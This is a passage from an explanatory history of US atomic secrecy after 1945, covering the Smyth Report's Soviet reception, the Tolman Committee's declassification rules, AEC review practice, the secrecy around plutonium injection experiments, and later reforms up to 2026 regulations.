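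The Soviet government had the report translated quickly. Printers had set the Russian text by mid-November 1945, and a publishing house for railway literature issued about 30,000 copies on 30 January 1946. Many went to scientists and engineers on the Soviet atomic project, but the book also reached readers outside it. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled in *The Gulag Archipelago*, which historians treat with some caution, that he had a copy for two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow cell.

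The Russian edition gave the Princeton text as its main source. Even so, it contained the sentence about Hanford, translated word for word.

Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, reviewed the translation in September 1948. He concluded that at least one technically trained person had gone through the Smyth Report in great detail, using more than one edition. The Americans had hoped Soviet readers would miss certain references, but Kramish thought this very unlikely. He wrote that the information about poisoning "most certainly has been compromised".

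Kramish was right that Soviet readers had the sentence. Some later writers go further and say that its removal alerted Soviet readers to its importance, which is plausible but harder to establish. The translators may have started from the August printing, which was available a month earlier, and then used the Princeton edition to revise their draft without asking why one sentence was missing. They also printed the sentence for 30,000 readers, which would be odd if they had recognised it as a clue to an American secret.

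The removal was also incomplete. A reader who compared several editions reported that the sentence was still in the British government's 1945 edition and in a reprint that the American Government Printing Office issued in 1947, two years after Groves had taken it out. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a more thorough retraction could have worked, though the chances were poor because the press already had the August copies.

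The August sentence is consistent with Smyth's later statement that his report had kept the xenon effect at Hanford secret, because the sentence warned of a serious problem without naming the substance responsible or giving a measurement. The warning could still have given an engineer a reason to investigate poisoning before building a large plant. No record cited by Kramish or later writers shows that a Soviet engineer did so because of this sentence.

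There is firmer evidence that a Soviet physicist learned something from another American omission, the papers that physicists withheld during the war. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on the historian Michael Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, recounts how Georgii Flerov published a paper on fission in an American journal and noticed that it drew no response in the journals there. He concluded that American physicists were working on the subject in secret, though he could not tell from the lack of response what that work contained. When officials ignored him, he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

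### Was the outline worth more than the details?

Groves had protected the details but let Smyth publish which methods of producing bomb material had succeeded and roughly how each one worked. Critics thought this outline was the more valuable secret. Leo Szilard said the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel."

The Manhattan Project started without knowing which methods would work, so it paid to develop several at once. A country that began with the Smyth Report could put its money and its best engineers into a method that had already succeeded. It would still have to solve the detailed problems as they arose, but it would know that each had a solution. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear weapons programme, called the report's details invaluable for this reason. He said that in a large field of research, nothing matters more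 than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed, even if one knows only the basic principles.

Groves thought that the outline could not be kept secret, because anyone could soon have learned it from the newspapers. The project had built enormous plants and employed hundreds of thousands of people, and reporters now knew what the plants were for. Goldschmidt agreed on this point. Like Groves, he believed that complete silence would have caused leaks, and he thought that publishing the report had been wise on balance. This is compatible with his opinion that the report was valuable to foreign governments. If the press would have revealed the outline anyway, the report gave it to them somewhat earlier and in a tidier form.

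In the hearings of the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), on 28 November 1945, Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked Groves, in effect, how much time knowledge could save if he had to start again with no plants, only his experience and knowledge. Groves answered that with full authority he could produce a bomb in probably two years, compared with almost three the first time.

Groves's estimate implies that complete knowledge of the American project, including what Smyth left out, would save about a year. The report alone should have saved less, which fits Chadwick's figure of three months at most. But Groves was answering without preparation and imagining a project backed by American industry. A country with less to spend might gain more from learning which expensive methods would work.

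He then said that the job might take five to ten years if other people could interfere, because someone would always propose a better process and the time would be spent settling the argument. He was complaining about meddling at home, but his point helps his critics. A foreign project could lose years in the same way, and a published account of the methods that had worked would help its leaders end such arguments.

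Historians of the Soviet project mostly side with the critics on what the report contained, but are more careful about its effect. According to the Shepherd Express's summary of his book, Gordin found that the United States had published too little for anyone to build a bomb but enough to give a highly organised state a general blueprint. Schweber and Wellerstein write in the symposium that the Soviets learned the scope and general direction of a successful programme from the report, but add that having information is not the same as using it. Soviet engineers did consult the report in a number of cases to see how the Americans had dealt with an obstacle.

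It is unclear how much time this saved them. Barton Bernstein, a historian of American nuclear policy, pointed out in the same symposium that important parts of the Soviet story remain secret. Soviet spies had also supplied classified reports, which experts had to check against open sources, so the contribution of the Smyth Report is hard to separate from that of the spies' reports.

Smyth thought that nobody could estimate how much the report had helped the Soviet Union, and that knowing the basic principles and knowing that a bomb would work had mattered more than anything the Americans published. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb very quickly even though the United States had released no official information about it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because by then the Soviet Union had its own laboratories, plants and experienced weapon designers. In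 1945 it had much less to build on, so an outline would have been more useful.

Groves expected the withheld details to hold the Soviet Union back for a long time. In the autumn of 1945 he gave several estimates of how long it would take to get a bomb. They ranged from five to twenty years, and he thought twenty the most likely, but it took four. Gordin explains the error partly by Groves's belief that pure science mattered little compared with advanced engineering. Flawed information about Soviet uranium also contributed, so the forecast does not by itself prove that he had protected the wrong secrets.

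Most of the project's senior scientists put little faith in individual technical secrets of either kind. When Oppenheimer and others drafted an American plan for the international control of atomic energy in 1946, they based it on controlling uranium ore.

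## Who decided which other atomic research could be released?

Scientists made most of the decisions about what else to release from the atomic project, using rules that seven of their colleagues wrote in November 1945. The Army had the final say until the end of 1946, and the AEC after that.

The Smyth Report covered only a small part of the research. According to OSTI, scientists pressed for more openness and freedom of research, and contractors pressed the Army to declassify the reports on their wartime work. On 2 November 1945 Groves appointed a Committee on Declassification under Richard Tolman, his scientific adviser. He asked the committee how much the Army should declassify, by what rules, and which remaining secrets it could share with qualified people outside the project.

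### The Tolman Committee

Accounts of the committee's membership differ. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* names Tolman, Robert Bacher, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Frank Spedding and Harold Urey. OSTI leaves out Compton and includes John Ruhoff, an Army officer. John Manley, the Los Alamos physicist who had read the Philadelphia manuscript, wrote in *Physics Today* in November 1950 that Compton was a member and Ruhoff was the nonvoting secretary. Compton missed the committee's first meeting, in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November, which may explain why OSTI doesn't list him.

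Together, the members had run most of the project's research. Compton had headed the plutonium work, Lawrence the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium, Urey the other enrichment methods, Spedding the preparation of uranium metal, and Oppenheimer the design of the bomb. They knew which facts had been hard to discover, though as scientists they also had an interest in publication. They sent Groves their first report on 17 November, three days after the meeting ended.

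The committee told him that concealing scientific information could not contribute to national security in the long term. It accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years ahead. Manley attributed this view to the members' experience during the war, when they had been under great pressure to fill gaps in basic knowledge despite the high standard of prewar American science. The members could not test their forecast, and their advice also depended on the chance of war, which physicists and chemists were no better placed to judge than anyone else.

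The committee listed eight reasons for releasing information. Six were that release could advance science or technology, either in general, in nonmilitary nuclear work, or in military nuclear work. The other two were that people outside the project already substantially knew the information, or could readily obtain it by theory or minor experiments. The committee's reasons against release were harm to military security, to the American position in international discussions, and to the government's patents.

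Tolman's committee counted progress in military nuclear science as a reason for release because the weapons laboratories would also benefit from open research. The committee gave the reasons no fixed weights and expected their importance to change with experience, the state of knowledge and the international situation. It asked reviewers to weigh benefits against harms, whereas Smyth's rules had set conditions that each fact had to meet.

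It considered two more criteria and rejected both. One would have favoured releasing information that could not be kept secret. The other would have counted against a release that failed to credit different workers fairly, a concern Groves had raised over the Smyth Report.

The committee then sorted the project's topics into three classes.

| Class | When to release | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Immediately | Most instruments and techniques; fluorine chemistry; elementary theory of piles; chemistry and physics of fission products; medical research, including studies from Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
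| II | On a date that depends on how likely and how near war seems | Nuclear properties of certain critical isotopes; theory and operation of the units that produced bomb material; theories of weapon efficiency |
| III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design, behaviour and use; production figures; stocks of material and bombs; key technological achievements |

Fluorine chemistry was in Class I because it was so important to industry, even though the gaseous diffusion plant used a compound of uranium and fluorine. The size of the bomb stockpile was in Class III for a different reason from weapon design. The committee considered such disclosures matters of military policy and wanted to leave them to the President and Congress. But it did not say how to release Class III information, and Manley still found the procedure obscure in 1950. When Senator Brien McMahon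 proposed a discussion of whether to publish the stockpile figures, a remark by the President quickly ended it.

The committee listed about a dozen "classified substances", including most of the elements from thorium upwards, and considered the chemistry, metallurgy, physics, nuclear physics and technology of each one separately. Most of the chemistry, metallurgy and ordinary physics went into Class I, most of the nuclear properties into Class II, and all of the technology into Class II or III. Groves had wanted little chemistry or metallurgy in Smyth's chapter on Los Alamos. The committee was willing to release much of both, but not the production processes that depended on them.

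In late December the committee asked twelve companies that had worked on the project for suggestions. Its second and third reports, in January and June 1946, mostly added detail. Groves cleared the policy with Truman in March, and the declassification guide came out on the 30th.

The guide was classified, and the Army issued it in six versions. All six listed the same topics for release, but each listed the forbidden topics for only one part of the project, because a complete list would have given the reader a picture of the whole project. The public had only a press release of 4 February 1946 describing the committee's recommendations. Officials declassified the committee's reports in the 1970s, according to FAS's *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

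### How a report was reviewed

If a chemist on the plutonium project wanted to publish a report on fission products in the summer of 1946, the report went first to the director responsible for the laboratory's contract. He checked whether it could be declassified and whether releasing it would harm the government's patent position, since publishing an invention can make it impossible to patent later.

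If the director saw no objection, he chose a Responsible Reviewer, a scientist in the same field. The reviewer compared the report with the guide in detail and also considered patents. Tolman's committee intended him to have the main responsibility. When the reviewer and the director agreed on release, the director sent a recommendation to the District Declassification Officer at Oak Ridge, the project's headquarters in Tennessee. That officer, William Hutchinson, who dealt with the Philadelphia authors that same summer, made the final decision.

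If the director and the reviewer disagreed, the report went to a Senior Responsible Reviewer, who made the final decision. Groves appointed four of them in July 1946: Warren Johnson for piles, Willard Libby for gaseous diffusion, Robert Thornton for electromagnetic separation and Manley for weapons. The four also met as a committee, because the members of Tolman's committee had become too busy to answer questions quickly.

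Manley described several kinds of cases that reviewers could argue about at length. If physicists before the war had measured a nuclear constant to within 10 percent, and the project had then measured it to within 2 percent, reviewers had to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth protecting and whether publication would tell a rival which value the Americans trusted. They also disagreed about whether to publish the chemical and physical properties of plutonium. Some saw no point when nobody outside the project had any plutonium. Others thought that an outside chemist might fit the data into a larger pattern, which would help the project too.

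The origin of a result could also matter. A measurement might look like academic curiosity if it came from a university, but suggest a line of weapons work if it came from Los Alamos. The argument against withholding such results was that a competent rival would recognise their value without knowing where they came from. Manley pointed out that people arguing for secrecy often assumed other countries would follow much the same path as the United States, which was hard to prove or disprove.

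### Was everything not on the list forbidden?

In the first months, the Army applied the guide rigidly. Authors could publish an item only if the guide specifically stated that it was unclassified. Several scientists objected that Tolman's committee had meant to give broad guidance and leave the details to the reviewers.

Manley put the choice to Colonel Nichols, the head of the Manhattan District, in a letter of 11 July 1946. The guide could be "a body of law" that covered every possible point, which anyone could apply without knowing any science, or it could be an aid that competent people used to make consistent judgments. No list written in March 1946 could have anticipated every result in thousands of reports, so the Army's reading of the guide as law would have kept much harmless work secret merely because nobody had thought to mention it.

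Nichols's deputy, Colonel Kirkpatrick, replied on 22 July that the review of scientific documents would always require "a high degree of professional competence". He cautiously described the reviewers' task as deciding whether a document met the guide's definition of releasable information. But Quist records that the Army soon accepted the reviewers' judgment as an essential part of the process. By late October Groves had also authorized the senior reviewers to recommend changes to the guide.

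The senior reviewers argued for more openness than Tolman's committee, which had seen good reasons for close control if war was likely soon. The reviewers wrote to Groves after their first meeting, in Berkeley in August, that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to do so for even a year or two was bad for the country.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

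Congress then wrote a stricter test into law. The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. The Act made such data secret from the start, without anyone having to classify them. The AEC's five commissioners could remove an item from the category only if they determined that it could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security."

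Under Tolman's criteria, a large benefit to American science could outweigh a small benefit to a rival, but the Act's test was based only on harm. James Beckerley, the AEC's second director of classification, said it was hard to conclude that releasing an item would do no harm, and at that time almost any technical paper on atomic energy might have given some help to an adversary.

The Act also included an opposing principle, that the spread of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged" for the sake of scientific progress. But it banned any exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

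In practice, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept the system it had inherited. Its *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) reaffirmed the Manhattan District's policy and warned against "permanently locking up all our information." By 1949 the commissioners described secrecy as a balance between an item's value to hostile interests and what the United States would gain by releasing it. This is much closer to Tolman's criteria than to the wording of the Act. The Act probably had the most effect on doubtful items, where a cautious official could now point to a law.

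Britain and Canada, which had shared in the wartime work, adopted the American guide, and officials from the three countries met in November 1947 to make sure they applied it in the same way. The AEC did not want publication abroad to force it to declassify information. In March 1947 it told its staff that, for certain topics, nothing released in a foreign country since 30 March 1946 could serve as authority for declassification, so information on those topics could be public abroad and still secret in the United States.

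Some decisions followed neither set of rules. In 1947 and 1948, AEC officials told the classification staff not to declassify documents on the Manhattan Project's radiation experiments on people. Their reasons included public relations, possible lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment", according to a 1995 report by a government advisory committee that Quist cites. Tolman's committee had put medical research in Class I, and embarrassment was not among its three reasons for secrecy.

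### How much the reviewers released

The reviewers had cleared only about 500 documents by the end of 1946, a number that many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant. OSTI defends the reviewers, saying they had spent much of their time studying complicated technical subjects and preparing detailed guides. The full procedure had also been in effect for only about seven months.

Declassification increased the next year. The Atomic Energy Commission reported in February 1948 that it had received about 1,200 documents for declassification during 1947, and that its 120 reviewers had recommended releasing over 1,000 after making changes and deletions. The cleared material included enough basic reactor theory for colleges to teach the subject at an elementary level.

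Most of the research remained classified despite the high approval rate. Directors forwarded only what they thought the guide allowed, so the reviewers rarely saw the more sensitive research. The AEC's libraries held 18,000 classified research reports at the time, while the AEC had distributed nearly 1,700 declassified documents. During 1947 it circulated about 3,000 classified reports among its own laboratories, roughly three times as many as its reviewers cleared for the public.

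The AEC printed nearly 162,000 copies of the cleared documents, sent sets to 150 depository libraries, sold copies through the Department of Commerce and prepared abstracts of 700 of them. Some of the documents also appeared in scientific journals.

Physics Today's *AEC News* (1949) reports that only 5 percent of more than 2,000 declassified papers were on industrial technology. The AEC's explanation was that scientists had pushed for declassification much harder than engineers had. That is plausible, since the system depended on people submitting their work, but Tolman's classes would have had the same effect because they held back the technology of the classified substances and released much of the science. An advisory committee of engineers and business journalists later searched secret patent files and the records of electromagnetic separation, and found no "huge amount" of information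 that industry was missing, according to Physics Today's *AEC Group Reports* (1951).

### Research that needed no review

Tolman's committee had recommended in January 1946 that officials declassify all research in a few carefully chosen fields. The Army had adopted this approach two months earlier for research that OSRD had done on its behalf. But officials kept reviewing atomic research document by document for more than two years. Manley blamed a "panicky attitude" after the war, when many people wanted complete secrecy for anything remotely connected with the atom.

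On 17 September 1948 the AEC finally issued a list of unclassified fields of research. It covered most of Class I, but not theoretical work on fission, weapons and piles, and added the chemistry, physics and nuclear physics of most elements lighter than thorium. A laboratory needed permission from its AEC operations office to work in these fields without secrecy. The laboratory's director could then release a report on his own authority if he found no Restricted Data in it.

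Manley thought this did much more than simplify the procedure. Scientists in the listed fields no longer had to treat their results as secret until someone cleared them. According to AEC figures he cited, 60 percent of 1,250 papers in 1949 reached the public without going through the central office. The formal system cleared the other 500 or so, roughly half as many as in 1947. The growth in publication therefore came from exempting research from review.

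A physicist could publish a paper on an obscure isotope much more easily than an article explaining atomic weapons policy to the general public. Manley imagined an AEC employee who wrote about the bomb and took care to use no classified information. The Office of Classification would check the technical content, and as many as nine other offices and divisions might comment on whether publication was desirable. The article could then go to the commissioners, a congressional committee, the Defense and State Departments and finally the President. Manley deliberately included every possible step in this hypothetical case, but he insisted that the route existed.

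In mid-1949 the AEC moved its declassification staff into a new office under a director of classification. Until then, they had worked under the person responsible for promoting the spread of atomic information, which looked like a conflict of interest.

### The National Nuclear Energy Series

The project also planned to publish its research in books. *The National Nuclear Energy Series* (Lundberg, 2000) traces the plan to 1945, when it called for a hundred volumes in ten divisions, with a division for each major part of the work. By early 1948 the AEC expected 110 volumes and hoped to declassify about half of them, which would make some 25,000 pages public. TIME reported that the AEC meant to issue more than 100 volumes within two years.

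Some reviewers argued that the facts in the series would do more damage collected in one volume than scattered through many papers. Manley conceded that a collection would make a rival's work easier, but thought any reasonably active competitor would be willing to compile one himself.

McGraw-Hill published 29 volumes, in 35 books, between 1948 and 1956. The AEC issued others as technical reports. Lundberg, a collector, pieced together a list of the volumes from library catalogues and a 1999 report by Sandia National Laboratories, and counts 62 that were unclassified, 17 that were still classified and 21 that nobody wrote.

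The McGraw-Hill titles follow Tolman's classes closely. Nine of the 29 volumes are about medicine, biology or the toxic effects of uranium, and many of the others are about chemistry. The gaseous diffusion division had at least sixteen numbered volumes, but McGraw-Hill published only one. Los Alamos contributed three volumes, on electronics, radiation counters and miscellaneous laboratory techniques, and none on the bomb.

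Secrecy does not explain all the gaps. Los Alamos was also writing a classified series about its wartime research. Edward Hammel, who had worked there during the war, looked for the series' chapter on plutonium metallurgy when he needed material for an anniversary book. He recounts in *Documents and related materials* (1996), his report on the origin of the series, that the chapter did not exist. Eric Jette, who had led the plutonium metallurgy group and also advised the senior reviewers on declassifying chemistry and metallurgy, was supposed to write it. He left Los Alamos in 1956 and died in 1963 without having finished it. Colleagues who already had access to the series could have read the chapter without a reviewer clearing it.

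## How much atomic research stayed secret, and for how long?

The government had declassified all the basic science of atomic energy by 1953, but about half of the information on weapon technology was still secret forty years later. Quist records these mid-1990s figures from the Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's secrets in 1977.

| Subject | Share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
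| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | about 50% | 1989 |
| Weapon technology | about 50% | 1993 |

Tolman's committee proposed roughly this order in 1945. But the AEC released its reactor technology during the Cold War, without waiting for the danger of war to pass, because the country's leaders wanted a nuclear power industry.

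The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the commissioners release anything that posed no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had required them to rule out every possible harm. By January 1960 they had declassified nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium. Power companies could use it to make reactor fuel, but the same technology can also be used to separate plutonium for bombs.

Uranium enrichment stayed secret longer, although the power industry needed enriched fuel too. A 1967 AEC review reaffirmed secrecy for gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and any other method that might produce substantial quantities of bomb material. The pressure for release came from companies that wanted to build plants. In 1974 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany declassified part of their centrifuge technology to help their joint enrichment company, URENCO. The United States did much the same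 in 1978 to lower the cost of building a plant in Ohio. Even after declassification, people still needed a clearance to read the European material.

Weapon designs do not necessarily become safer to publish as they age. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) points out that protecting old designs and outdated production methods was a low priority during the Cold War because the Soviet Union already knew about them. Both became more sensitive afterwards, because a simple design might suit a new nuclear state or a terrorist group better than an advanced one. Figures on stocks of bomb material became less sensitive, since they would mainly have helped Soviet war planners.

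### What the percentages measure

The Department's figures are useful for tracing the order in which subjects became public, but much less so for judging how much a reader could obtain. Quist does not explain how the figures were counted. If officials counted topics in their classification guides, a minor topic would count as much as the principle of implosion. Quist thinks the 1993 declassifications may have been the largest by volume, but that the Smyth Report probably revealed more that was useful to a country seeking the bomb.

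The figure of 100 percent for basic science also depends on how officials defined "basic science." In 1950 the AEC's policy was that basic science should be free "except where it is directly related to weapons." Officials could therefore keep a nuclear measurement secret and count it as weapon technology.

A subject can also be declassified while most of the documents about it remain classified. By 1995 the Department of Energy had declared all its information on health, safety and the environment unclassified in principle. But much of that information was in documents that also contained real secrets, and reviewers had to check each document before outsiders could read it. The Department estimated that it held 280 million classified pages. The National Research Council considered the estimate very uncertain, but calculated that reviewing that many pages by the usual methods would take almost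 9,000 person-years. The Department was also creating classified documents faster than it released old ones.

### Two mass reviews

The AEC tried several times to declassify its files in bulk. From April 1955 to February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers met at Oak Ridge to review 30,773 Secret reports. The review was part of the effort to open atomic energy to industry that accompanied Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The reviewers declassified 10,916 reports, or 35 percent, and lowered another 8,574 to Confidential. This helped power companies, whose staff could read Confidential reports with a new, simpler clearance. The other 11,283 stayed Secret.

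A second review in 1957 covered 18,677 documents and declassified 49 percent of them. By then a new guide had released nearly everything about civilian reactors, which probably explains the higher share. Neither result shows how much of the AEC's research was harmless, because officials had selected the documents for their interest to industry.

The largest review began in July 1971, during the controversy over the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. The AEC wanted to make sure it held no unnecessarily classified documents. By the end of 1978, reviewers had gone through about 2.78 million documents, most of them from inactive files, and declassified about 1.46 million.

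The reviewers worked fast because one reviewer could now declassify a document alone, whereas the AEC normally required two. Most were technical experts who did not necessarily know the classification rules, and some judged papers outside their fields. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days. That is about 470 documents per person per day, or one a minute over an eight-hour day.

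In the open section of the Los Alamos library in May 1978, someone without a clearance found a report that a reviewer had declassified by mistake. It contained significant information on weapon design. The Energy Department then picked out about 2,000 declassified weapon reports by their titles, reread them and reclassified about 100. A year later the same person found another such report in the same library, this time while doing research for the American Civil Liberties Union. The research was connected to the government's lawsuit to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

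The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated at the request of a Senate subcommittee and reported that 6 percent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. The Department estimated an error rate of 1 to 3 percent for the whole programme. Both could be right, since a weapons laboratory would have had more dangerous files than most other sites. But 6 percent of the 234,315 documents that reviewers declassified in those 33 days is about 14,000, or almost 1 percent of the programme's total. If the two offices counted errors in the same way, an overall rate of 1 percent would mean there were hardly any mistakes among the other 1.2 million documents.

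In the second half of 1979 the Department decided to protect every document from the programme as if it were still classified. It began by re-reviewing the roughly 36,000 documents for which it had issued declassification notices, and left the other 1.4 million until someone needed them. By either estimate of the error rate, well over 90 percent of these documents contained no secrets. They were still awaiting review in December 1993, when the Department agreed to release them after one further review instead of two.

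Much the same happened in the 1990s. President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most historical records after 25 years, and some agencies released whole series of files after checking only a sample. The order did not cover atomic secrets, but some of the files contained them. In 1998 Congress required a page-by-page search of the records unless they were highly unlikely to contain atomic information. The Energy Department then checked 948,000 pages that other agencies had already made public and found atomic secrets on 14,890 of them, about 1.6 percent. Meanwhile, a scandal over Chinese nuclear espionage led Energy Secretary Bill Richardson to halt the Department's own declassification programme, according to the History News Network.

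Quist concludes that large reviews will always release some secrets by mistake unless the government spends a great deal to prevent it. The National Research Council noted that a mistaken release may be impossible to undo, which gives officials a reason to classify too much. Wrongly keeping a document secret is easier to correct, but outsiders who cannot see it are unlikely to notice the mistake.

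### The radiation experiments

Officials also kept some records secret because they were embarrassing. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project had injected plutonium into hospital patients to study how the body distributes and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because the declassification guide already allowed the release of everything in it. The AEC took over a few weeks later and reversed his recommendation.

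The *ACHRE Report*, published by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1995, includes documents that give the reasons. In February 1947 an AEC declassification officer called the paper on the two patients the most dangerous of those under review. He thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent, but the paper did not mention any. He feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow. In March the AEC reclassified the paper. That summer the declassification officer at Argonne, the AEC laboratory near Chicago, asked again for its release and added that the laboratory's directors of biology and health saw no harm to the national interest, but the AEC still refused.

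An April 1947 memo made this a general policy. Staff had to classify as secret any paper on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) reported the memo when the committee released its documents. In public, the AEC maintained that secrecy in science should be limited to national security.

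In 1947 the AEC drew up ethical rules to protect patients. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that doctors should inject substances such as plutonium only if they might help the patient, and only with the patient's documented consent. Officials then used these conditions to decide which earlier experiments they could declassify. All seventeen plutonium injections before Wilson's letters violated both conditions, so the records stayed secret.

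The policy soon affected ordinary safety research too. According to notes in the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' report, the declassification staff at first treated even routine checks on plant workers as human experiments. Harold Hodge, chief pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, objected in February 1948 that nothing in one disputed chapter was an experiment on people, unless measuring a man's height counted as one. The AEC's medical adviser had proposed in September 1947 that every document about a known medical or public health hazard be classified as confidential. Public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical reports before their release until at least April 1949. The insurance office warned that one paper on radiation and metals might arouse "claim consciousness" among former employees, though it did not predict serious harm to the AEC.

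In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and the Rochester doctors began to write what they hoped would be the definitive report on plutonium in the human body. Its data became the basis for widespread safety procedures, but the AEC classified it as Confidential and the public could not obtain it until 1971. Workers may therefore have benefited from the findings while outside scientists could not check them. The Energy Department's current list of basic science includes medicine, so this report is also an exception to the claim that all basic science was open by 1953.

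The plutonium injection records are the clearest case of atomic safety information that officials kept secret for reasons other than security. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments cautioned, however, that some officials may have believed bad publicity would itself endanger national security by weakening support for the atomic programme. The committee also noted that researchers had openly published some of their radiation experiments on people, and that the government rarely classified such research after about 1950. But in the early 1970s, officials reportedly still gave bad publicity as a reason for withholding details of the plutonium injections.

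News reports about the experiments caused a public outcry in late 1993, and the committee spent the next year and a half collecting records and hearing witnesses. It judged that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). The government put nearly 300,000 pages of records online. *Building Public Trust*, its response to the committee, mentions about 7,000 documents that agencies declassified for the collection. Many of the others had never been classified, but the public had been unable to see them for other reasons, such as being scattered through agency files.

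### The reforms of the 1990s

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced an Openness Initiative in December 1993, and two months later she asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the Energy Department's secrecy rules. The Academy's National Research Council issued its report in August 1995.

The National Research Council found that the Department's basic order on classification did not prohibit officials from classifying Restricted Data to conceal violations of law or errors, or to prevent embarrassment. A presidential order already prohibited this for ordinary national security information. The council recommended a regulation that would extend the prohibition to Restricted Data and also prohibit delaying declassification for the same reasons.

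The council also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Restricted Data was secret from the start, so anyone who wanted to release it had to make the case. The council thought those who wanted secrecy should instead have to show that the damage to national security clearly outweighed both the public benefit of release and the cost of keeping the secret. It summed up its aim as "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for fewer secrets. To work through the backlog faster, it recommended that the Department try using artificial intelligence to pick out the documents most likely to contain Restricted Data.

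The Department carried out its own review from 1995 to 1997, with about 50 people in seven working groups. They proposed 21 principles. Under one, officials should classify health, safety and environmental information only when national security "clearly" outweighed the public's need to know. Another barred officials from classifying information to conceal errors or violations of law, or to prevent embarrassment. The reviewers also asked Congress to end the rule that atomic information is secret from the start.

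Quist thought that only four of the 21 principles resembled statements of policy, and he did not count the ban on concealing errors among them. He also complained that the Department declassified some topics without enough further study. Still, the review led to the release of some 70 categories of information, according to *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### The rules in 2026

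The Department of Energy issued its first regulation on classifying Restricted Data in 1997 and replaced it in 2018 with *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. The text in force in the summer of 2026, which is in the Code of Federal Regulations under the same title, includes several of the reforms, some in a weaker form.

| Proposal of the 1990s | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Those who want secrecy must justify it | Officials may not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need |
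| Weigh the public benefit of release | The criteria include public discussion, education and economic growth, but give them no fixed weight |
| Never classify to hide errors or prevent embarrassment | Adopted as a prohibition |
| Classify health and safety information only if security clearly outweighs the public's need to know | Officials may not withhold information "bearing solely on" health, safety or the environment |
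| End automatic secrecy for new atomic information | Not adopted; such information is presumed secret until an official decides |

Withholding the plutonium reports for the reasons the AEC gave would now break the rules, because officials had found no secrets in them and wanted to avoid embarrassment. But the word "solely" limits the protection for safety information, so a report on a hazard in an enrichment plant could stay secret if it revealed how the plant worked. The regulation makes a similar distinction for weapons. The existence of certain safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident, is presumed to be public, but any weakness that could allow sabotage or unauthorised use is presumed to be secret.

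Officials who knowingly or negligently misclassify information face penalties ranging from a reprimand to criminal prosecution. But usually only people with access to the information can tell that someone has misclassified it. The AEC's 1947 memos were also internal, and outsiders learned of the policy decades later.

Restricted Data never becomes public automatically with age. The Department must review its classification guides at least every five years and release whatever no longer meets the criteria. A leak does not declassify Restricted Data, and people with access to it may not confirm or correct what they read in the open literature, which is essentially what Norris Bradbury advised in 1946. The current rules also allow the Department to classify information that private citizens produce without a government contract, which settles a question that the Philadelphia physicists' book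 had raised. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can make that decision, in writing and with a public notice.

These rules may not be permanent. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (May 2026) announced expiry dates for many of the Department's regulations. The change was to take effect on 13 July unless significant objections arrived by 29 June. The regulation on Restricted Data would then lapse in July 2031 unless the Secretary extended it, and the Department would have to invite public comment first. Restricted Data would remain secret because Congress created that category by law. The ban on using the category to hide errors or withhold safety information exists only in the regulation and would lapse with it.

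## How did MIT's radar research become a 28-volume series?

The Radiation Laboratory began planning its books before the war ended, kept a paid staff together to write them, and cleared the outlines with military officers before submitting the finished text. McGraw-Hill published 27 technical volumes between 1947 and 1951 and an index in 1953.

The index volume, edited by Keith Henney, opens with essays by Vannevar Bush, Karl Compton, laboratory director Lee DuBridge and series editor Louis Ridenour. Ridenour gives the fullest account of how the books came about. He was describing his own project, but he included figures and admitted several difficulties.

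### The laboratory

About 15 physicists met at MIT on 10 November 1940 to start the laboratory. Compton had expected to put it in an Army hangar in Washington, but the Army withdrew the site just before the NDRC met to consider the plan. The staff grew to more than 400 by the attack on Pearl Harbor and almost 4,000 by the end of the war. They worked on about 100 models of radar for use on land, at sea and in the air. They also developed Loran, a navigation system that let ships and aircraft find their position by comparing the arrival times of radio pulses from different stations. By DuBridge's figures, industry had produced over $1.5 billion worth of equipment that originated at the laboratory, and another $1 billion worth was on order when the war ended.

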